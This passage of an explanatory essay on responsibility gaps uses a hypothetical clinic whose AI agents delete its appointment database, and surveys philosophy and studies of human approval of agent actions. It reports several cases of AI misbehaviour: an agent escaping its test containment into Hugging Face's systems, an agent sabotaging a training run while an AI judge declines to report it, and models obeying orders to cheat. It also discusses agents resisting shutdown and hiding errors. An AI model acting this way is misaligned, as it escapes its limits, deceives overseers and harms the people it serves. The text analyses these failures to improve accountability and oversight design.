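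Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) explains what these levels mean in organisations. A first-order gap often shows that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way, and a second-order gap often shows that the leadership did not define the managers' roles properly. An orchestrator can't answer for a gap, so the clinic should ask who chose the arrangement. If Planwright set up a vote among three agents when it could have named one reviewer, Planwright is responsible for leaving nobody accountable for the result.

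Larger arrangements are harder to check. A program given the whole tree can find gaps quickly, but 20 agents with two choices each produce more than a million end points. Jiang and Naumov therefore study a compact description, in which each agent acts once in a fixed order and a logical formula defines which combinations of choices are acceptable. They count only violations of the formula as harms, so many arrangements have no gap even without a dictator.

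With this description, checking that every harm has at least one responsible agent is Π₃-complete, and checking that none has more than one is Π₂-complete. Both are probably harder than the NP-complete problems. The first is so hard because, for every combination of choices, some agent must have had an action that would have worked against every later response. Checking that every harm has exactly one responsible agent combines both tests but is only Π₂-complete, because once an agent can guarantee an acceptable result, later agents' choices must make no difference, and this condition is simpler to check.

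### What the approver knew

Being able to prevent an outcome is of little use to someone who doesn't know which action would prevent it. After a tied council election in Northumberland in 2017, the candidates drew straws. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks the losing one. He could have won by picking the other, so under the definition so far he is responsible for losing. This is absurd, because he couldn't tell which straw was long.

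Naumov and Tao therefore require that the agent also know what to do. Roughly, the same action must prevent the harm in every situation the agent can't tell apart from the real one. They call this epistemic responsibility.

Suppose the clinic's administrator sees two data stores named "vol-07" and "vol-12". One holds the appointments, and the other holds old records that the clinic must erase today. The administrator can approve one deletion or reject both, but doesn't know which choice is right, and so is not epistemically responsible for getting it wrong. With a long list of uninformative names, the administrator faces the same problem many times.

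However, the stricter definition does not excuse the administrator for the loss of the appointments, considered by itself. Rejecting the whole list would have saved them, and the administrator needed no information about the stores to know that. The definition requires that a person knew how to prevent a loss, but they need not have had any reason to expect it. Anyone who can reject a list is therefore responsible for every harm that follows from approving it, even if the list looked safe.

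The theorem also becomes weaker. If every path has an agent who at some point knows how to force Yes and how to force No, there is no gap. If there is no gap, every path has an agent who at some point knows how to force one outcome and has a way of forcing the other, perhaps without knowing it. Naumov and Tao give examples showing that neither statement is true in reverse.

The administrator with two stores is an agent of the weaker kind. Rejecting both deletions would guarantee the wrong result. There is also a way to get the right result, but the administrator doesn't know what it is. If the wrong store is deleted, there is a responsibility gap. Planwright could close it by showing when staff last opened each store, if that is enough to tell the two apart. The administrator would then know how to get either result and would be responsible for the choice.

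### Does autonomy make accountability impossible?

Naumov and Tao's theorem allows a designer to close every gap by giving somebody the final say and the necessary information. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions:

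- *Attributability*: an agent has a share of the responsibility only if it had a causal effect on the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: an agent's share is no larger than the probability it could have given the outcome, knowing its own action and the information it had.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one agent's share reaches a set minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only to systems with a feedback loop that includes people and AI agents, such as traders and trading programs that keep reacting to each other. It measures an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that each AI agent mixes a human-aligned policy with its own, that the feedback settles into a single stable result, and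 that agents can foresee an outcome if and only if they have a causal effect on it.

Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, and *n* the number of agents in the smallest such loop, including people. The argument has three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the agents in the loop, so by attributability nobody else can have a share.
2. Nobody in the loop can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because the AI agents' behaviour is too hard to predict. By the foreseeability bound, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
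3. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold is called the Accountability Horizon, and it is about 0.67 for a loop of three agents. If Λ is 0.7, each agent's share of the responsibility is at most 0.3, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the argument does not use non-vacuity. The result follows from the other three conditions and the claim in step 2 about what agents can foresee.

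The proof of that claim has a flaw. It limits how much an agent's information reveals about the outcome, then applies the same limit to the probability the agent can give that outcome. But if an outcome happens 95 per cent of the time, every agent can expect it with 95 per cent confidence, even if its own information reveals nothing more. A formula in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the limit in step 2 leaves it out. Tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems do not show whether the claim is true, because they calculate the unassigned share from the theorem's own formula. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the tests check only internal consistency.

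The conditions can also conflict without any AI. Suppose a technician working alone runs a command with a 5 per cent chance of wiping the appointment database, and the database is wiped. The foreseeability bound limits the technician's share of responsibility to 0.05, but completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, and nobody else can hold the rest. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases below the threshold only by assuming that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1. The problem therefore comes largely from capping responsibility for a harm at the probability of that harm, and it would arise for most rare accidents.

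Even if we accept the theorem as stated, it would exclude few systems like the clinic's. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's own medical example, a physician and two AI agents form a loop, and Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold. The theorem does not apply if the clinic's agents produce one list, the administrator approves it and C carries it out, because no step feeds back into an earlier one. It could apply if the orchestrator kept revising its list in response to the administrator's rejections.

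If a system does exceed the threshold, its designer could reduce the agents' autonomy or drop a condition. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that better transparency cannot help while autonomy stays the same, but by their definition, showing supervisors more of what an agent believes lowers its autonomy. Dropping the attributability condition would be a poor choice because the clinic could then blame an overseer who had no influence on the outcome.

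The foreseeability bound is easier to replace. The clinic could hold people responsible if they should have foreseen a serious risk, without making their share depend on the risk's exact size. Completeness is also optional, because responsibility doesn't have to be a fixed amount that people divide. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. Counterfactual responsibility isn't divided either, so the orchestrator's power to prevent a deletion doesn't reduce the administrator's responsibility for approving it.

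## Deciding whether anyone is morally to blame

Planwright and the administrator could each have saved the appointments, but that does not mean either is to blame. Someone who could have prevented a harm may have had no reason to expect it. Some philosophers argue that when software is autonomous enough, everyone involved has this excuse, so it can cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

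*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, so an operator who follows the manual can predict and control it. You are at fault if you burn your house down with a candle, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes, because nobody who lights a candle expects that.

Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. The delay does not show a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

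In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks whom we should try for the war crime. Programmers who were not negligent are not to blame, because they could not predict or control a system that learns from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nothing we did to it would count as punishment.

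In general form, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known that it might follow.
2. The makers and users of a sufficiently autonomous system lack this control and knowledge.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame either.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for the harm.

Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap they create. Sparrow concludes from the same gap that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

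Both wrote long before language-model agents existed. Unlike the lift, the clinic's orchestrator might not learn while in use, but the argument applies to any system whose makers and users cannot predict what it will do.

### An older problem with a similar result

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes this problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated it in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). No one person decides everything about a company's software. Separate teams write separate parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Developers now also build on models that many other people helped train.

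Many hands and the responsibility gap can both leave a harm without a culprit, but for different reasons. Suppose that clerks from two firms had done the work of A, B and C with pen and paper. The clinic would still struggle to find anyone who did enough, or knew enough, to deserve blame for the whole loss, although no machine was involved. Now suppose that one programmer builds a learning system, owns it and runs it alone. There is only one pair of hands, yet Matthias's argument still applies. (The theorem about elected dictatorships by Naumov and Tao concerns gaps that arise from how a group decides.)

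The problem of many hands is often the easier one, because some of the excuses people give are bad. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives the example "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse the others too, and nobody would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. We may not be able to name the person responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but we may be able to name whoever skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. At the clinic, we should ask who let C start without a result from B, as well as who lost the appointments.

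Thompson admits that this has a limit. An engineer who left out one condition made a modest mistake, but patients missed treatment as a result. Even after we blame everyone for exactly what they did, the harm may seem greater than all their faults combined.

### Four things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is at least four connected problems. The last column of the table applies them to the clinic.

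| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to each other | The administrator cannot tell a patient why the database was on the list |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | A state-run clinic cannot explain the deletion to an inquiry because Planwright keeps its software secret |
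| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | Before the loss, no engineer at Planwright thinks it is their job to make C wait |

Matthias and Sparrow focus on culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, and that AI adds to them by making decisions harder to predict and explain.

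Closing one gap can leave another open. Suppose an inquiry finds that a Planwright engineer was careless. The patients then have someone to blame, but they may never learn why the orchestrator chose deletion that day. The gaps can also make each other worse, since engineers who expect to have a good excuse have less reason to look for dangers.

### What the makers could have known

Only the second premise, that makers and users lack control and knowledge, depends on how the system plans. Under HTN planning, the clinic loses its appointments if A's mark is wrong and B records a backup that does not exist. Whoever wrote the *delete* method could have predicted this without running the system, because the method removes any store that has both entries, whether or not they are true. They could also have added a condition, such as that nobody had opened the store that week. Matthias would probably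 agree that there is no gap here. He regards systems built on written rules as a minor problem, because people can inspect and correct the rules.

The method's author is not excused even if A is a trained model that nobody can fully predict, because the author needed to know only that marks are sometimes wrong. Unpredictability is a better excuse if the planner combined hundreds of methods in a way that no one imagined, or if it learned its methods from data and no one had a chance to check them before use. Whether harm is foreseeable therefore depends more on having a short, readable set of rules than on using HTN planning.

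When an orchestrator decomposes a task, no person writes the steps. Given the same request, the orchestrator might have archived the scans, compressed them or deleted something. Planwright's engineers could not have known that it would delete this clinic's appointments on this day. A harmful goal can also be divided into steps that each look harmless, so the people or agents who carry them out may know even less than the engineers and lack the knowledge that blame requires.

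Planwright could have foreseen this kind of error, because its orchestrator can delete data and relies on marks that are sometimes wrong and checks that are sometimes skipped. Suppose tests had shown that A wrongly marks a live database in one clean-up out of 200, and that B skips its check in one out of 50. If the two mistakes are independent, both happen in one clean-up out of 10,000. If Planwright's customers run 20,000 clean-ups a year, the company should expect the mistakes to coincide about twice a year, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one coincidence. Customers will then lose data unless they notice in time or have backups.

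For a clinic that runs one clean-up a month, the chance is about one in 800 a year. The accident is therefore almost certain for the developer but very unlikely for the customer, which is a strong reason to expect more foresight from Planwright.

### Whether foreseeing a kind of error is enough

Matthias argues that statistics of this sort do not help to decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error. He is right that the figure cannot rule out an error in a particular lift. But negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a risk one should have known about, and a person can be negligent without knowing when or where the harm will occur. A restaurant that stores chicken in a warm room is negligent even though it cannot predict which customer will fall ill.

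Thompson applies this standard to large organisations. In his view, an executive who should have known that a kind of mistake was probable cannot plead ignorance merely because nobody could have foreseen which subordinate would neglect which procedure. Such mistakes are probable when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. He adds that the standard should depend partly on the stakes, so it should be strict for medical records.

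The standard becomes unfair if the kind of harm is defined too broadly. Everybody can foresee that something will go wrong with any new technology, and if that were enough, every developer would be negligent. The kind of harm has to be specific enough to point to a precaution, and the precaution has to be worth taking. "C may delete live data because nobody checked it" passes this test, since Planwright could have made C wait for B by adding a single condition to the code.

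A different accident might not pass this test. Suppose the orchestrator switches off the service that texts reminders to patients, to save money on the enormous logs it produces, and patients forget to come. Planwright might reasonably say that it never thought of this. The best objection is that an agent with permission to change anything will sooner or later change something important, so Planwright should have restricted what the orchestrator could change without asking. This is persuasive if the orchestrator had unlimited access to the clinic's systems, but less so if Planwright had already limited it to storage and logs, tested it at several clinics and required approval for every change.

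Companies can also make errors sound like nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues describe how developers treat "bugs" as inevitable, and how machine learning strengthens this excuse. If a company promises that its program will detect skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy, it can call each wrong diagnosis an expected error. They worry that nobody will be blamed for these errors. But a company that calls an error expected can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. If Storesift says that every marking program makes some wrong marks, it has to explain why it did not warn Planwright. If it did warn Planwright, Planwright has to explain why it let C act on the marks without a check.

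As the clinic's case stands, Planwright was negligent under either way of planning. The people at Planwright who approved the sequence are to blame for careless design, unless they had a good excuse, such as a manager who overruled them, but none of them chose to delete the appointments. Sparrow could accept this, because his argument covers only harms that happen even though everyone took reasonable care. These are probably a small share of the harms that careless companies would like to describe that way.

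### The case against the gap

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but see no great cause for concern, and those who are worried. The doubters dispute different premises.

Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders do have control over autonomous weapons, and that a person can be responsible by virtue of being in command. Similarly, whoever can withhold C's permission to delete data controls whether C deletes anything, even without controlling which store C would choose. But this kind of control can be very slight. A manager who could in theory have switched off any of 300 agents, and had no reason to pick this one, controlled the outcome only in a sense that would make almost anyone in charge of anything responsible.

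Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" means only that we cannot always predict what a weapon will do, then sending it into action may be close enough to firing long-range artillery. The officer accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. In his view, the comparison fails only when the machine really chooses its own targets. The comparison seems fair for today's agents, because running without a prompt at each step does not show that they choose in Sparrow's sense.

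Sparrow expects machines to occupy a middle ground for the foreseeable future, and compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to bear the blame. But the comparison also helps his critics, because we blame people who send children into battle, and recruiting young children as soldiers is itself a war crime. Sparrow could answer that we blame these people for using children at all, and that nobody is to blame for the particular killings. That matters only if we need someone to blame for each killing, rather than just someone to blame for making such killings likely.

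Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that we do not need to find a culprit for every harm. If everyone took proper care, nobody is to blame, and if somebody did not, the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real danger is a control gap, which exists when a machine has too little control over its own behaviour to make its risks acceptable. By this measure, something was wrong with Planwright's product from the day it went on sale, even at clinics that never lost any data. Looking for control gaps directs attention to the design before anyone is hurt, unlike looking for culprits.

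Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse through nobody's fault, and we accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because society has settled standards of care for bridges but is still debating them for AI. An AI system's behaviour depends on a chain of manufacturers, programmers and users, none of whom has exclusive control.

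This objection shows that it is hard to tell negligence from a blameless accident, but not that there is no one to blame. Until there are settled standards, investigators will disagree about whether Planwright took enough care. They can avoid most of this dispute in the clinic's case, because letting a deletion go ahead without the check that was supposed to come first would be careless in any industry.

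Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be a problem at all. Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise this position as a belief that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. For example, an insurance fund could pay the patients without anyone being to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that with no one to blame, people would have less incentive to prevent harm, victims would be less likely to receive compensation, and their anger would have no legitimate target and might find a scapegoat. The law can supply incentives and compensation without blame, so the strongest reply to Königs is that victims' anger would have no legitimate target. A patient who missed chemotherapy may want somebody to admit that they did wrong, which an insurance payment doesn't provide.

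In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. For instance, people can ask who deserved blame at the moment of the accident, and they can also demand that someone put things right and do better in future. This accurately describes much of what happens after an accident. Defenders of the gap can reply that it doesn't answer the question of blame, since Planwright could repair its software thoroughly without anyone having deserved blame for the loss.

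On balance, the sceptics are right about the clinic and most cases like it. They are less convincing about accidents that happen even when everyone has taken care. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would treat these like harm from a storm, but Planwright would have chosen to expose patients to a small risk and made money from doing so. It therefore seems to owe them something even if it was not at fault.

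### Taking responsibility without being at fault

One way to settle who is responsible is for someone to volunteer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to be responsible for whatever autonomous robots do. This answers Sparrow's worry that punishing an officer for a machine's decision would be unfair, because the officer has consented.

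Consent can make a punishment less unfair, but it is hard to see how it could make someone deserve blame. If a friend offers to take the blame for your speeding, you are still the one who drove too fast. Maximilian Kiener therefore defends the more modest proposal that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by an AI system, before or after it happens. Planwright's chief executive could tell the patients, "You may put your questions to me, and I will answer for this," without confessing to a fault. That would create a duty to explain and, unlike blaming an engineer, would help close the gap in moral accountability.

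Thompson points out that officials who could not have prevented a disaster often "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences, which is a reason to be suspicious of such announcements. Taking responsibility means little unless the person makes some sacrifice, such as spending time with the patients, publishing the record of the run or giving up a bonus, and it also depends on someone being willing to do it.

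Trystan Goetze's idea of moral entanglement removes that weakness. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe it as a form of vicarious responsibility, like an employer's for an employee. Parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window are expected to apologise and help, even if they brought the child up well and could not have stopped the throw. Saying only that it wasn't their fault would miss something about their relation to the child. In the same way, Planwright's engineers could be too closely involved with C to treat its actions as a stranger's. The comparison explains why a careful engineer might feel bound to apologise. It works less well for someone who wrote a small part of a model that thousands of companies use and who has never heard of the clinic.

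Sven Nyholm questions whether machines act by themselves. He suggests seeing a machine as working with the people who set its goals, supervise it and can stop or change it, and looking for responsibility among those people. For the clinic, this points to the administrator, who set the goal, and to Planwright, which could update the orchestrator. The advantage is that nobody has to decide whether the orchestrator is an agent in its own right. A danger is that someone who supervises in name only will take the blame for everyone else, becoming what critics call a moral crumple zone.

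We could also blame the company. Christian List compares AI systems to group agents such as companies and states, which can act on aims and judgments that no single member holds. If companies are agents, Planwright may be to blame for a culture of releasing products too early, even if each engineer acted reasonably. Thompson thinks it matters little in practice whether organisations are moral agents, because we can fine and condemn them either way. But he objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because that treats all its members alike, whatever each did, and because individuals still have to bear the penalty and carry out the reforms.

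Thompson's own remedy is to make somebody responsible for the organisation's design. After a failure, the organisation appoints overseers who must watch for faults in its structure and correct them or recommend changes. If the failure recurs, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to it. The overseers must be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and must know the organisation well. These requirements conflict, because the people who know most usually learned it from colleagues they depend on. An outside auditor might not discover that Planwright's engineers routinely ignore skipped checks, and an insider who did might keep quiet.

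Thompson does not think this forward-looking duty should replace an inquiry into who did what. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. Thompson considers this a mistake, because an account that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers. Many software companies hold "blameless" reviews after an outage because they expect staff to speak more freely if they have nothing to fear. Planwright could use such a review to find out what happened, but not to decide whether anyone owes the patients an apology.

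Danaher, by contrast, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses carries the burden. Suppose the clinic can treat only 50 of the 80 patients whose appointments vanished this week. If a machine picks the 50 by a defensible rule, no nurse has to live with having turned away the other 30. This is a humane reason for delegating, although someone still has to choose the rule and ought to be able to defend it. It does not help Planwright, because the deletion was not a tragic choice, since the clinic could have archived the scans and kept everything.

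### Whether an AI system could answer for itself

All these proposals are attempts to find a person or company to blame, on the premise that the AI system cannot be. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which plays an active part in a shooting but intends nothing. The comparison fits a simple program better than an agent that can discuss its instructions and explain what it did. But accountability includes bearing consequences as well as explaining, and it is unclear whether C could bear any.

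Sparrow argues that switching a robot off, damaging it or withholding its wages would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us as a person's suffering does. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if we later found it was innocent. He does not believe that machines will ever meet these conditions. If they did, there would be little point in sending them to war instead of soldiers, because their deaths would matter too.

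DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion without taking a position on whether AI systems are conscious. A human technician about to delete a database knows that a mistake could end their career. An AI agent has no career or reputation to protect, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but this changes a product and does not influence the agent's choice beforehand the way the threat of dismissal influences the technician's. The people and organisations around the agent bear the consequences, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry.

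He also discusses a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agent broke out of its test environment through an unknown flaw and, while looking for solutions to the test, got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

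The incident may resemble the case that Matthias predicted, because no person directed the individual steps, but OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", since it was still pursuing the task it had been given. Nobody could have predicted the 17,600 actions, but people had foreseen that a system built to break into computers might break out of its own, which is why the containment was there. Whether anyone was negligent depends on how good the containment was for a system of that ability.

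The asymmetry would remain even if the agent had better foresight. C might correctly predict that deleting the database will leave patients without treatment, and delete it anyway if its training rewarded finishing the task. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might come to care about their own survival or reputation, and so be deterred by penalties. But he doubts that this would make them safer, because a system that wants to keep its authority has a reason to resist shutdown and hide its mistakes. An agent that B's makers had taught to fear replacement might check backups more carefully, or it might skip the check and take more care to hide that.

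One could reply that we don't hold autopilots accountable either, only the companies that make and use them. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but argues that a penalty for the company doesn't restrain the agent when it acts unless the company has already responded to the threat of that penalty by limiting what the agent can do. He recommends that the process that proposes an action never be its only reviewer. Adding a second AI agent as a reviewer is not always enough. In one of Anthropic's simulations, an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge that reviewed the record declined to report it because it had the same objection. If Planwright had added an agent to review C's deletions, the company would have needed to give that reviewer different information from C's, and preferably a different model.

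## Judging the people who delegated or approved

The clinic's administrator asked for a 30 per cent saving and approved a list. In a highly automated plan, people may do nothing else. Blame still requires knowledge and control, but each of these acts gives a person only a little of both. Someone who sets a goal controls the plan's direction but may never see its steps. An approver sees a step, or a description of one, but may not be able to tell what it will lead to.

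### Asking for a result without saying how

A person who delegates a task may not know how an agent will do it, and may prefer not to know. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it to. Participants did the die-roll task, a standard measure of dishonesty. They saw ten die rolls in private and reported a number for each, earning one US cent per point, so anyone willing to lie could earn the most by reporting a six every time.

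In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for which number to report for each possible roll. Others chose training data from three sets of examples, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high, or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

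| Who reported, and on what instructions | People who chose honesty |
| :- | :- |
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following rules | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| A machine, given a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a second study, of 801 people, those in the three machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead. About half of them delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The figure for the dial may overstate dishonesty, because anyone who turned the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as partly dishonest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers.

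Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's wish to think of themselves as honest, which makes cheating uncomfortable. It is hard to feel honest while writing "if the roll is two, report six", but someone who turns a dial to "profit" can earn the same money and still say that they never asked for a lie.

People mostly instruct today's agents in ordinary language. In a third study, people asked for cheating in about 25 per cent of their written instructions, roughly the same share as when they set rules, and they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people. In this task and a similar one about taxes, Köbis and colleagues found that human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of orders to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and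 current ones may refuse more often. Reluctant employees used to limit what a dishonest manager could get done, and a more obedient agent removes that limit.

A vague goal is a poor excuse for someone who gains from the wrong it leads to. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing programs that companies had set to maximise profit. The programs prompted drivers to move elsewhere to create artificial surge prices. Even a manager who never ordered such a trick is to blame for setting the goal without limits if they could see that it rewarded such tricks. They are more to blame if they kept both the goal and the money after finding out.

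A useful test is whether the person would have given the order in plain words. Someone who wants the extra money but would be ashamed to write "always report six" is using the dial to avoid giving an order they want carried out. The clinic's administrator would never have written "delete the appointments", and gained nothing from their loss. Archiving the scans would also have met the target without harm. A more careful request would have said that staff must keep everything they use, but anyone competent doing the job would have assumed that. The administrator therefore deserves little blame for the goal.

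Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people easily claim they did not know how a machine would interpret an instruction. Planwright could follow this advice by having the orchestrator state, before it starts, that its plan involves deleting data. The administrator could then no longer claim ignorance of the deletion, but would have one more thing to approve.

### The moral crumple zone

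A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the idea to people who had little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

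Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to "human error". The phrase meant the operators, not the designers of the control room or the managers who had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their mistakes as isolated events when other people had created the conditions for them.

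In some accidents, the operator does not become a crumple zone that absorbs the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had traced it to the software before the press heard of it. Elish expects operators to be most at risk of being blamed just after a highly publicised accident.

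The clinic's administrator would be in this position on the first morning. The approval is in the log, with a name and a time. Only someone who can read Planwright's code could find out that C never had to wait for B.

### How often approvers notice a problem

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls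 this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, the experiment suggests that combining the two safeguards would add little protection, because the testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through. People might do better if they saw fewer requests, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

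Many users give up on approvals altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

Better information makes a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so only the earlier steps show that anything is wrong. The researchers showed each of 80 volunteers 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four kinds of screen.

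| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

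With only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The difference between the first and third rows is much larger, so an approver who saw only a short description has a fair complaint against whoever designed the screen. But even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Checking finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills work with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic tests missed. The participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that their solution was right at four or five out of five.

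The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of care than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A visible failure also made them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

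Making an agent's work easier to read can give people false confidence in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study with 12 participants, people found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The researchers warn that the usual practice of describing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

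Users seem to think harder about plans than about single steps. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for permission. Users may have rejected some of those plans as unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the figure does not prove that they notice danger. Still, the difference is a reason to ask the administrator one question about the whole clean-up before it starts, instead of many along the way.

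### How observers divide the blame

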